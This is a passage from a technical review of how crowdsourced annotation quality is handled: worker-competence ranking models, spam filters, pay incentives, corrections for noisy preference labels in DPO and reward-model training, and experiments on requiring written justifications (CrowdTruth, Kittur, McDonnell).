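| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 7 seconds |

On FaceAge, modelling workers gains only a fifth of a percentage point, possibly because the project had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, leaving little spam to correct. On Passage, the gain is one to two points, and the older Crowd-BT ranks first.

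The methods differ more when the data contains spam. Shejole and colleagues added random clickers, workers who always favoured one side, adversaries, or an equal mixture, up to eight for every ten original workers. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost a lot of accuracy. Including adversaries makes the test somewhat flattering to the methods, because a worker has to read a pair to get it reliably wrong, and workers trying to save effort are unlikely to do that.

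In simulations without adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the competence methods when comparisons were scarce. Estimating an extra number for each worker reduces accuracy if the worker has made only a few choices. BoRaEM's theoretical guarantee also covers only scores between −0.1 and 0.1, where even an ideal worker would prefer the best item to the worst only 55% of the time.

### A minority with different taste

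When workers compare the ages of people in photographs, a negative β can help recover usable labels from someone who misread "older" as "younger", because the people have real ages. This reasoning doesn't carry over to preferences between chatbot answers, which have no such factual order.

Suppose ten workers each compare 100 pairs, and each pair has a long answer and a short one that are equally accurate. Seven workers prefer long answers and three prefer short ones. All ten read carefully, and each chooses the length they prefer 88% of the time. Long answers get 65% of the votes (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12).

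Plain Bradley–Terry converts the 65% into a gap of 0.63 points in favour of long answers. The competence model can fit the data better, with a gap of 2 points, β = 1 for the seven workers and β = −1 for the other three. This fit reproduces every worker's record and implies that an ideal worker prefers the long answer 88% of the time. Deleting the three workers' data would have given the same result.

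It can be worse than deletion for new pairs. Suppose only the three workers see a new pair, and all of them choose the short answer. The model treats each vote as 7.4 times as likely if the long answer is two points ahead as if it is two points behind. If the model started with equal odds on those two possibilities, the three votes for the short answer would raise the odds that the long answer is better to about 400 to 1.

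A floor of zero on β would stop this reversal, but the model would then rate the three workers as no more competent than random spammers, and the gap would still be 2. Their β can also be zero without a floor. If half the pairs depend on accuracy, where all ten workers agree, and half depend on length, the three agree with the majority's scores on 88% of the accuracy pairs and 12% of the length pairs. The average is 50%, the same as random answering, so the model gives no weight to their good judgments of accuracy.

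One could reply that a chatbot has to give some answer, and no answer will suit everyone's taste. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) takes the population's average perception as the truth for subjective qualities such as toxicity, citing the "average person" of American obscenity law. Its method ranks items from comparisons with Elo, the chess rating system, and does not weight workers. In the paper's simulations, this method resisted spam better than majority voting.

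But the competence model doesn't find the average either. The average of the ten workers' own gaps is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points, and plain Bradley–Terry's 0.63 is much closer to that than the competence model's 2. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also assume that opinions cluster around a single peak, which isn't true of two opposed camps. On questions of taste where minority opinions matter, plain Bradley–Terry may be the better choice, provided the project has another way to keep spammers out.

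### Checking workers one at a time

Another way is to test each worker separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this is difficult when the labels are preferences. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a vote for B is not an error, because three in ten careful people would choose B. The company also can't judge a worker by the finished chatbot, because it has pooled all the workers' labels.

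They assume that a worker judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This model is equivalent to Crowd-BT's model of a worker. They then compare two ways of estimating η. In expert monitoring, an expert labels some of the same pairs and the company counts how often the two agree. In self-consistency monitoring, the worker sees some pairs twice and the company counts how often the answer is the same.

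P(agrees with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

P(agrees with own earlier answer) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (e − ½), where p is the chance that a careful worker prefers the first answer and e is the chance that the expert does. A careful worker contradicts herself on a fraction δ/2 of repeated comparisons.

For pairs that split both careful workers and experts 70–30, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful worker agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a pure guesser 50%. If careful workers contradict themselves on 5% of repeats, they agree with themselves 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the guesser. Telling these two workers apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes roughly 420 expert labels or about 7 repeats. Telling a fully careful worker from one who is careful 80% of the time takes about 10,000 expert labels or 110 repeats.

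Those figures apply when the company simply compares an expert's labels with the worker's. Liu, Wang and colleagues also did the calculation for an ideal checker who knew how the whole population would divide on each pair. On three of four public datasets, even this checker would need 100 to 500 labels per worker. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

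The case for repeats depends on why people disagree. A 70–30 split could mean that 70% of people always prefer A, or that everybody prefers A 70% of the time. In the first case, careful workers give the same answer on repeats. In the second, a careful worker gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is also how often she agrees with the expert, so repeats lose their advantage. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but Liu, Wang and colleagues assume values of δ instead of measuring it. In their payment simulations, a careful worker contradicts herself on just 1% of repeats.

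A worker can also be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated comparison, and so does someone who always clicks left, unless the project swaps the sides. The coin-flip model doesn't account for either kind of worker.

### Paying for careful work

A company that can measure workers' care can tie pay to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the worker's agreement rate. They examine how far each scheme falls short of the ideal case, in which the company observes η directly. With n checked pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, and no other scheme improves on the 1/n rate. Increasing the number of checked pairs from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the shortfall about 14-fold with the bonus and 100-fold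 with proportional pay.

These results assume that the company knows how much workers value money and dislike effort, that each worker keeps to one level of care for all pairs, and that extra care never gets easier as quality rises. They also assume that workers dislike risk, because the shortfall comes from compensating workers for the luck involved in a small sample of checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if workers cared only about average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. If the measure is self-agreement, proportional pay gives the top rate to a worker who always picks the longer answer.

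A follow-up by the same group, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), tested a bonus on 90 workers from the platform Prolific. Each worker did nine comparisons, two of which were checks, and got the bonus if they answered both checks correctly. For half the workers, the checks were real comparisons with known answers. For the other half, they were comparisons with an added instruction about what to choose. In both groups, workers who passed were more accurate on the remaining questions, and the real comparisons separated good workers from bad ones more clearly. But both groups were offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people worked because of it. Someone guessing at random would also pass both checks a quarter of the time.

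### Correcting for noise during training

A developer can also leave the bad labels in and adjust the training. If labels flip at random at a known rate ε, there is an exact correction for DPO, the method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons. DPO assigns each comparison a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the adjusted version:

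corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the formula gives 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the reversed loss. When this is averaged over random flips, the reversed terms cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would give. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because labels flipped at random half the time carry no information about the clean labels.

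Reward models can stay fairly accurate when some of their training labels are random, even without a correction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on graded preferences from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, stayed close to its accuracy with the original labels. Accuracy was still 75.7% with half replaced, and 53.2%, near chance, with all replaced.

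Systematic errors are harder to generalise about. In the same experiment, shifting labels consistently along their scale did almost no harm, presumably because the shifted labels still carried most of the information about which answers were better. Errors that depend on a feature of the answers, such as length, are more worrying. Suppose longer answers win half of all comparisons. They still win half if 20% of the labels flip at random, but their share drops to 30% if all those flips fall on pairs that the longer answer had won. The model then learns that people prefer shorter answers.

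Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of error on a small language model, flipping labels at random in some runs and by length, to favour short answers, in others. Dr. DPO, a rival method that explicitly allows for noise, did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length. Correcting for the wrong kind of noise can evidently be worse than not correcting at all. Complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026), so real noise is also unlikely to be uniform.

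Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, does not assume a noise rate. It nudges the model in the direction that most reduces its average preference for the winning answers in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. GAPO beat the other methods under both kinds of noise, but it is weak at detecting bad labels. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, only 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped ones.

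On a larger model, GAPO stayed ahead of SimPO, a standard method, but lost slightly more to label noise. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO scored 27.8% and SimPO 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. Without the added flips, Cho and colleagues report 35.7% for GAPO and 32.1% for SimPO.

### Deleting suspicious comparisons

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest test of cleaning. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four public preference datasets, some labeled by humans and some by AI. Some methods used an AI judge or reward models to flag comparisons that looked wrong, while others selected for features such as complex prompts. Yeh and Li then trained a chatbot by DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for four of the options.

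| Dataset | No cleaning | AI judge, remove | Majority of six reward models, remove | Majority of six reward models, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the comparisons that most of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on all four datasets, and no other method beat leaving the data uncleaned on all of them. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases, so a project that picked a method at random would have been more likely to lower this score than to raise it.

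Much of the winning method's benefit may have come from removing poor prompts, which have little to do with careless workers, rather than from removing wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that it flagged and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the labels could not have fixed those comparisons, and some flagged labels were already correct.

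The scoring may also favour this method, because it removes human choices that conflict with reward models' ratings and another reward model then scores the result. An AI judge also rated the chatbots trained on cleaned data as better or tied in 65% to 77% of cases, though counting ties makes it easier to exceed 50%. A careful person with unusual taste would disagree with the six reward models, as would someone clicking carelessly. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a true label for each comparison, they cannot measure how many bad or good labels a method removes.

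## The effort-consistency check in the projects that introduced it

Most of the methods so far work on answers workers have already given, whereas effort-consistency checks change the task itself. The CrowdTruth team tried one while collecting medical data and later named it the "in-task effort consistency check".

The team came mainly from VU University Amsterdam and IBM. IBM wanted to adapt Watson, its question-answering system, to medicine and needed labelled sentences to train it. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower saw a sentence with two highlighted terms and decided how the sentence related them. One example, with "erythromycin" and "syphilis" highlighted, reports that the drug failed to cure the disease in a pregnant woman. Workers chose from 12 relations, such as "treats", "causes" and "contraindicates", and could tick more than one. There were also two no-category options: NONE,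 if the sentence did not relate the terms, and OTHER, if it related them in a way not on the list.

*Measuring Crowd Truth* (Soberón, Aroyo and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of the task in which all workers also had to justify their choice. If they ticked a relation, they marked the words in the sentence that signalled it. Those who ticked NONE or OTHER had no such words to mark, so they typed a reason.

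Marking a word takes a moment, but typing a reason for choosing NONE takes more time and thought. Asking for a justification may therefore cancel NONE's usual speed advantage and even make it the answer that takes the most effort. A careless worker can then save time by ticking "treats" and marking any word, and an honest worker who is unsure will be tempted to do the same.

### Thirty-five sentences, with and without explanations

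Soberón and colleagues first collected explanations to check their disagreement filters, which flag workers who keep disagreeing with everyone else. The labels didn't require explanations, and collecting them took time and money, so the team looked for other benefits. They hoped that asking for explanations would drive away people who wanted the most pay for the least effort. They also worried that good workers would leave for easier jobs, and thought they might have to raise the pay to keep them.

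Soberón and colleagues tested whether requiring explanations discourages bad workers by running the same 35 sentences four times. They ran the task with and without required explanations, both on Mechanical Turk alone and across CrowdFlower's many sources of workers. Each run collected 18 judgments per sentence from 67 to 77 workers. Workers spent substantially longer on a sentence when they had to explain their answers. The disagreement filters flagged between six and nine workers in every run, so the researchers could not say whether the requirement discouraged bad workers.

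The team had answers to identical sentences from both versions of the task, so it could have counted how often workers chose NONE in each, but the paper reports only the number of suspected spammers.

A large effect would have been visible. The two runs of each version produced about 1,260 judgments from roughly 140 workers. If 20% of those judgments were NONE, the smallest change distinguishable from chance would have been somewhere between three and nine percentage points, depending on how similar each worker's own answers were. By comparing the counts, the team would have learned whether the request changed the label distribution, but not why, since workers on these platforms choose their own jobs. A drop in NONE could mean that people answered differently or that the people who favored NONE had chosen other jobs.

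### Reading the explanations for spam

When Soberón and colleagues read through the data, they noticed four suspicious patterns and turned each into a filter:

- The worker typed random text or characters instead of valid words.
- The worker put the same text in the box for reasons and the box for marked words, although the instructions called for only one of them.
- The worker gave the same reason, or marked the same words, for every sentence.
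- The worker ticked NONE or OTHER together with a relation, which is a contradiction.

Only the first filter gives strong evidence of spamming. Soberón and colleagues concede that misusing NONE may show a misunderstanding of the task, and they say much the same about filling in both boxes. An honest worker could also trigger the third filter. If none of four sentences connects its two terms, the worker has the same reason for all four judgments and few ways to word it.

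The fourth filter doesn't need explanations, because the contradiction it catches is visible in the ticked boxes. A project could prevent it by having the form reject that combination. Soberón and colleagues still count it among their "explanation filters", so some of what those filters achieved didn't come from asking for explanations.

They tested the filters on two sets of 90 sentences, with 15 judgments per sentence. One set went to Mechanical Turk and the other to CrowdFlower's full range of sources. Before the analysis, they dropped everyone who had judged only one or two sentences, which removed 33 people from the first set and 51 from the second. They then read the remaining workers' answers and decided who was a spammer.

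| | Mechanical Turk | Many sources |
|---|---|---|
| Workers analysed | 110 | 93 |
| Spammers, according to the team's reading | 12 | 20 |
| Spammers' share of all judgments | 11% | 30% |
| Workers flagged by the disagreement filters | 12 | 10 |
| Flagged for invalid words | 1 | 12 |
| Flagged for the same text in both boxes | 7 | 8 |
| Flagged for the same text every time | 4 | 14 |
| Flagged for NONE or OTHER with a relation | 10 | 22 |
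| Flagged only by explanation filters | 14 | 30 |

On the Mechanical Turk set, the disagreement filters caught all 12 spammers and flagged nobody else. The explanation filters flagged 14 more people, but the team judged none of them to be spammers. Eight of the 14 had misused NONE or OTHER. A project that acted on every flag would have removed 14 of its 98 honest workers.

The set from many sources had more spam, and the explanations helped there. The disagreement filters alone found only half of the spammers, and their accuracy was 88%, compared with 78% for removing nobody. Their F-score, which combines the share of flagged workers who are spammers with the share of spammers who get flagged, was 0.66 out of a possible 1. A linear combination of disagreement and explanation filters reached 95% accuracy and an F-score of 0.88.

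We can work out roughly from those scores how the 93 workers were classified. The disagreement filters caught 10 spammers and flagged no honest workers. The combination seems to have caught 18 or 19 of the 20 spammers, but wrongly flagged three or four of the 73 honest workers. Catching nearly twice as many spammers is a real improvement, and many projects would accept that number of wrongly flagged workers to get it.

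The improvement in accuracy is less certain because it depends on about five workers. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Soberón and colleagues describe the test as small and ask for more data.

How a project combines the filters also matters. Between them, the disagreement and explanation filters flagged 40 of the 93 workers. At least 20 of those 40 were honest, and removing them all would give a project no better accuracy than removing nobody. The successful combination flagged only about 22 people, so it must have kept many workers whom only one filter had flagged. The paper doesn't give the cut-off, which a project would need in order to copy the method.

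The paper also gives two different figures for the number of spammers in this set, 20 in one place and 26 in another. The published scores fit 20, because with 26 spammers the disagreement filters would have had an accuracy of 83% and an F-score of 0.56.

A bigger weakness is that the people who designed the filters also decided who the spammers were, without independent evidence such as known-answer questions. They report only that they identified low-quality workers "from their answers". If they read the explanations while doing so, the same line of gibberish could have led them to label someone a spammer and then counted as a correct detection by the filter. The filter and the team did not always agree, since the one Mechanical Turk worker flagged for invalid words was not on the team's list of spammers. Still, the 95% measures agreement with the team's judgment of low-quality work in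 general, which includes honest confusion.

The paper doesn't report how the filters affected the label distribution. They may have changed it, because one of the four filters applies only to people who use NONE or OTHER. If those people choose NONE more often than everyone else, removing them makes NONE rarer in the data, whether or not they were spamming.

### The check gets a name and a new purpose

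In 2013 the explanations were meant to deter or expose spammers. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, gave them another purpose. They point out that the task takes much less time when nothing on the list applies, and that this "can bias the workers towards selecting the option that requires the least work". That bias could affect honest workers as well as spammers. The effort-consistency check is meant to reduce it by adding work to the quick answer. The explanations do not count as labels.

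The paper covers four tasks and describes a check in three of them:

| Task | What the worker does | Who must write a reason | Items | Workers per item | Pay per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | Ticks the relations between two terms | Anyone who says there is no relation | 975 sentences | 15 | 5 cents |
| Events on Twitter | Ticks which of eight news events a tweet is about and highlights the relevant words | Anyone who ticks "none of the above" | 3,019 tweets | 7 | 2 cents |
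| Events in the news | Highlights every word or phrase that describes an event | Anyone who marks three events or fewer | 200 sentences | 15 | 2 cents |
| Sounds | Types keywords for a recording | No check described | 284 recordings | 10 | 1 cent |

Dumitrache and colleagues started the pay at one cent and raised it until most workers rated it as fair. This was a sensible precaution, because workers have more reason to avoid a check that adds unpaid work.

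The Twitter task shows how the check could influence a borderline judgment. One tweet says that Norway now kills more whales than any other country because Japan has stopped whaling, and the list of events includes "Japan whaling and dolphin hunting". A worker who thinks the tweet is close enough to that event ticks it and highlights a word or two, while a worker who thinks the tweet is really about Norway has to write an explanation for the same two cents. If enough workers in the second group decide that the explanation isn't worth writing, the labels will overstate how many people think the tweet is about the event.

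Something similar could have happened in the medical task, where NONE was sometimes the right answer. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) describes a sentence about influenza treatments "such as antivirals and antibiotics". Some workers ticked "treats" for the highlighted terms, "antivirals" and "antibiotics", though neither treats the other. The paper explains that the workers were fooled because the sentence does express treatment, just not between those two terms. That is probably right, but ticking "treats" also let workers avoid the text box, and we can't tell from the answers alone which reason applied.

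The medical experts made the opposite kind of mistake by reading their own knowledge into a sentence. They labelled it as saying that haemophilia causes a joint disease, although it mentioned only that somebody had been the first to describe the relation between the two. A careful worker without medical training might have noticed that the sentence didn't say this, but would then have had to explain their answer.

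The news task creates a different incentive because its check depends on how many events a worker marks. If a sentence contains two events, a worker can mark both and explain why there are no others, or add two doubtful words and skip the explanation. The check is meant to stop workers from marking too few events, but it also gives them a reason to pad a short list to four.

The published results offer some indirect evidence on padding. Dumitrache and colleagues scored the workers against a list of trusted labels. The list included whatever the crowd and the experts agreed on, and one of the paper's authors settled each disagreement. When they picked one worker at random for each sentence, 99% of the words those workers had marked were on the list. This is only limited evidence that workers rarely padded, because a word marked for no good reason would usually have been on the list too. The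 precision, recall and accuracy figures together imply that the list contained about 80% of all the words under consideration.

The same workers found only 38% of the listed words, while the experts found 94%. Much under-marking therefore seems to have remained despite the check, although a list that includes words too liberally makes any worker's marking look incomplete. Nobody can tell whether the check reduced under-marking, because there was no comparison group of workers without the text box.

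The paper contains no such group for any of its tasks. Its experiments compare ways of combining workers' answers, mainly CrowdTruth's scores against majority voting, and keep the task design constant. The check may well do what its designers intended, but the paper's evidence would look much the same if the check did nothing or pushed workers too far the other way.

Even so, Dumitrache and colleagues conclude that in open-ended tasks the checks can "successfully" eliminate spammers, and that there is no need to enforce agreement beyond that. They describe no check for the sound task, one of their two open-ended tasks. Their procedure for removing spammers also ignores the written reasons, although reading those reasons was what helped in 2013. A text box that nobody reads can eliminate spammers only if they leave because of it, and the 2013 comparison did not show that they do.

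### A spam rule that always finds someone

The procedure that did remove workers uses CrowdTruth's two measures of a worker's agreement, one with other individual workers and one with the crowd as a whole, and sometimes the number of options the worker ticks per item. Dumitrache and colleagues treat workers as spammers if their scores "do not fall within the standard deviation for the task". The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so the cut-off depends on the crowd being tested, and the paper sets no fixed minimum level of agreement.

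In almost any crowd, somebody will be more than one standard deviation from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, 16% of workers will be that far below it even if none of them are spammers. Read literally, the rule also removes workers who agree unusually well with the others, which would double the figure to 32%. Dumitrache and colleagues say they are looking for workers "in constant disagreement", so they presumably mean only the lower end.

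The wording also leaves open whether a worker must score low on both measures of agreement or on at least one. The two measures are similar, so a correlation of 0.8 between them is plausible. At that correlation, removing workers who score low on both would exclude about 10% of an entirely honest crowd, and removing those who score low on at least one would exclude about 22%.

Adding spammers widens the spread and lowers the cut-off. In an invented example, 100 workers are scored on one measure of agreement. Honest workers average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and spammers average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

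| Spammers among 100 workers | Cut-off | Spammers removed | Honest workers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 19 | 0 |

With 20 spammers the rule works almost perfectly. With five, it removes more honest workers than spammers, and with 50 it misses most of the spammers. The example keeps the honest workers' average at 0.60 throughout, but in a real crowd more spam would lower that average too, so the last row overstates how far apart the two groups would stay. Project staff can't tell which row applies to their data unless they already know roughly how much spam it contains.

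The medical data allow a rough estimate of how much the team removed. Fifteen workers were supposed to judge each of the 975 sentences, but Dumitrache and colleagues report in the 2017 paper that only 149 sentences had 15 or more, apparently after spam removal. If every sentence started with exactly 15 workers and the losses were spread evenly, about 12% of the judgments were removed. Real spam could account for that, since spammers gave 11% of the judgments in the 2013 Mechanical Turk set, but the rule could also have produced the loss because it tends to remove the worst-scoring workers in any crowd.

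When there is little spam, dissenters are again the honest workers most at risk. In the sound task, one worker heard a balloon popping and another heard a gunshot, and Dumitrache and colleagues accept both descriptions as reasonable. The paper says that the rule is meant only to find outliers, not to penalize disagreement with the majority, but a worker who regularly hears gunshots where the others hear balloons is an outlier. The allowance for ambiguous items that Dumitrache and colleagues made in CrowdTruth 2.0 may help, but testing this requires data in which the spammers are known, such as the datasets on which Fleisig and colleagues later tested CrowdTruth.

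Dumitrache and colleagues say they checked the rule by manually examining a sample of the results. They don't report the size of the sample, the number of mistakes they found, or what happened to workers whom the rule had wrongly flagged.

Gerhard Wohlgenannt had asked for this kind of information in May 2017, when he reviewed an earlier draft by Dumitrache and colleagues for *Semantic Web*, a journal that publishes its reviews. He called the detection of spammers "very interesting" but noted that the paper didn't evaluate its heuristics, which made it hard to judge whether they worked. He asked for any data the team had on how well it detected spammers, but marked the request as optional. Another reviewer asked which thresholds the team had used for the measures other than its main score.

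By November 2017 Wohlgenannt was satisfied with the revisions to Dumitrache and colleagues' paper and recommended acceptance. The 2018 text still gives no error rates for the spam rule, though it comes closest where it mentions manual sampling.

In March 2018 a different reviewer asked whether the team had excluded spammers before calculating the majority vote. According to the 2018 text, it had. CrowdTruth and majority voting therefore start from the same cleaned data, which makes the comparison between them fairer but means that it does not test the cleaning. To test the spam rule, the team would have had to score the data with and without the workers it removed.

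The later reviews focused on the trusted labels. In June 2018 a reviewer of Dumitrache and colleagues' next draft objected that the team itself settled disagreements between the crowd and the experts, and asked for a comparison against the experts alone. The team added one, and CrowdTruth's advantage over majority voting essentially disappeared on the medical task but remained on the news and sound tasks.

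Dumitrache and colleagues' paper went through four rounds of review from April 2017, and nobody asked whether the text box changed workers' answers. The last reviewers recommended acceptance in November 2018 and January 2019, and the journal version, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2021), followed two years later.

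## Experiments on whether written justifications improve labels

The CrowdTruth team never measured how its text box affected the labels, but other groups have compared tasks with and without similar extra work. Asking for justifications could improve labels in three ways. Careless workers may see the extra work and leave. Workers who stay may think harder because they need a reason as well as an answer. The project can also check the justifications and discard labels whose reasons make no sense.

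If written justifications improve labels, the reason matters. If careless workers are leaving, nobody has to read the justifications, but the project should find out whether honest workers are leaving too. If workers are thinking harder, the labels record considered opinions instead of first impressions, which may not be what the project wanted. If the benefit comes from checking the justifications, somebody has to read them.

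An experiment with three groups of workers could separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of who accepts the job. The first group accepts an ordinary labelling job. The second accepts a job that says it requires reasons, but the project drops the requirement once they start. The third accepts the same job as the second and does write reasons. Comparing the first two groups' labels would show the effect of who accepts the job, and comparing the second and third groups' labels would show the effect of writing reasons, as long as few people quit midway. Filtering the third group's labels based on the written reasons would then show what checking adds. None of the experiments below included the second group.

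### Counting pictures before giving an opinion

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid workers five cents per task to rate 14 Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. The first version of the task already required workers to write what improvements each article needed. Nearly half of the 210 comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article.

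In the second version, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before they could rate it. They then explained their rating. The aim was to make a believable fake answer take as much effort as an honest one.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
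| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Workers clearly behaved differently, but whether their ratings improved is less certain. With only 14 articles, a rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance. The second version also collected about 20 ratings per article instead of 15, which makes the averages slightly less noisy.

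The drop in useless comments is also partly due to a change in the question. The first version asked what the article needed, so a worker who thought it was fine could honestly answer "None." The second version asked workers to explain their rating, so "None" no longer made sense.

Much of the improvement could have come from a few workers not taking part in the second version. In the first version, eight of the 58 workers produced 90 of the 123 responses that Kittur and colleagues flagged as suspicious. Without those 90, the suspicious share would have been 28% instead of 59%. The researchers ran the two versions one after the other and did not assign workers at random, so they couldn't tell whether similar workers tried harder or different kinds of workers took the job.

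The counting questions may also have changed what workers looked for. Someone who has just counted an article's references will probably give references more weight when rating it. Kittur and colleagues think the ratings moved closer to the administrators' partly because the new questions resembled the checks experts make. That is an improvement if the administrators' standard is the right one, but in an opinion survey the counting questions would be leading questions.

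### Copying out the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how relevant a web page was to somebody's search, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In an example from the pilot, the searcher wanted to adopt a dog, and the page belonged to an animal sanctuary that seemed to specialise in pigs.

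One version of the task asked only for the label. Another also asked workers for a rationale, two or three sentences copied from the page to support the label. The researchers chose copied text over free text because software can check whether it appears on the page. When a page's text didn't help, for instance because the page was mostly images, workers could type a fixed sentence saying so, and they did in about 10% of cases.

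Each version collected five judgments on each of 700 pages. A third version, in which workers reviewed one another's judgments, brought the total to about 10,500 judgments. The correct labels came from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. The table shows accuracy against those labels, with majority voting wherever there were five workers.

| | Label only | Label and excerpt | Label and excerpt, after filtering |
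|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% | – |
| Five workers, relevant or not | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| One worker, three grades of relevance | 47% | 64% | – |
| Five workers, three grades of relevance | 74% | 84% | 91% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the middle column, so checking the text played no part in the rise from 65% to 80%. Either different people took the job or people did it more carefully.

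The published figures aren't quite consistent, however. Agreement in the label-only version, measured by a form of kappa for groups, was 0.61, which means that two workers gave the same yes/no verdict on at least 80% of pages on average. If workers agree that often but are right only 65% of the time, they must often be wrong together, and voting can't correct errors that most of them share. At those rates, a majority of five could be right on at most 78% of pages, yet the reported figure is 84%. With excerpts, the limit would be 87%, and the reported figure is 92%. The researchers combined votes on the four-point scale before converting them to yes or no, which may explain some of the gap. Every measure favours the excerpts, so they probably helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

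The excerpts seemed to add very little time. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. But only 8% of workers completed that many, or about 33 people in each version, though they supplied roughly half the judgments. New workers were much slower, and their times fell more gradually when they had to copy text. In the 2007 study that introduced rationales, Zaidan and colleagues found that marking reasons in film reviews doubled the time three trusted people needed.

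### Who takes the job

Kutlu and colleagues checked whether accuracy had improved because the excerpt version attracted more experienced workers. They could use only 43% of the data because they had lost the rest. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among workers with fewer than 20 tasks, and from 63% to 78.5% among those with more. The experienced group did about three quarters of this work in both versions, so a change in experience doesn't explain the improvement.

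A change in how carefully people worked might still explain the results. "Experienced" workers were only those who had completed 20 of these tasks, and someone who disliked copying text could have left after two. Both versions paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided the job that looked slower, abandoned it or rushed. In a smaller pilot, the excerpt version paid ten cents and the label-only version five, and the results pointed the same way. Equal pay can't be the whole explanation, then, but workers could still choose their jobs.

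In most research on crowd work, a difference in label quality between two job designs may arise because the designs attracted different workers. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, varied the pay, effort and entry requirements of a relevance-judging job that produced 19,200 labels. They warn that the conditions of a job influence who does it.

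A project that just wants good labels may only need to attract a better crowd. Eickhoff and de Vries (2012), in *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, argue that discouraging cheats is better than catching them, because catching them uses up time and money. They expect cheats to try a series of simple tricks and move on to another job if none of them works. Their experiments grew out of two jobs with very different rates of cheating, one asking whether web pages were relevant to a search and the other asking whether pages suited children of various ages and including a short survey. The jobs also differed in subject and pay (two cents and five), so comparing them can't show which feature put cheats off.

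Eickhoff and de Vries count a worker as a cheat on a set of ten judgments if the worker misses a simple attention check or disagrees with the majority on at least half of the questions. This definition would also be a problem for questions of opinion, because a new design that reduces the number of cheats may have driven away careless workers, people with unusual opinions, or both.

### Checking the excerpts

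The last column of the accuracy table comes from a filter that compares workers' excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues expected good workers to copy similar passages, so they treated an unusual excerpt as a sign of weak work. For each page, the filter does the following:

1. It scores the similarity of every pair of excerpts from 0 to 1, according to how many characters match.
2. It takes the highest score and rounds it down to the nearest tenth. If the closest pair scores 0.87, the cut-off is 0.8.
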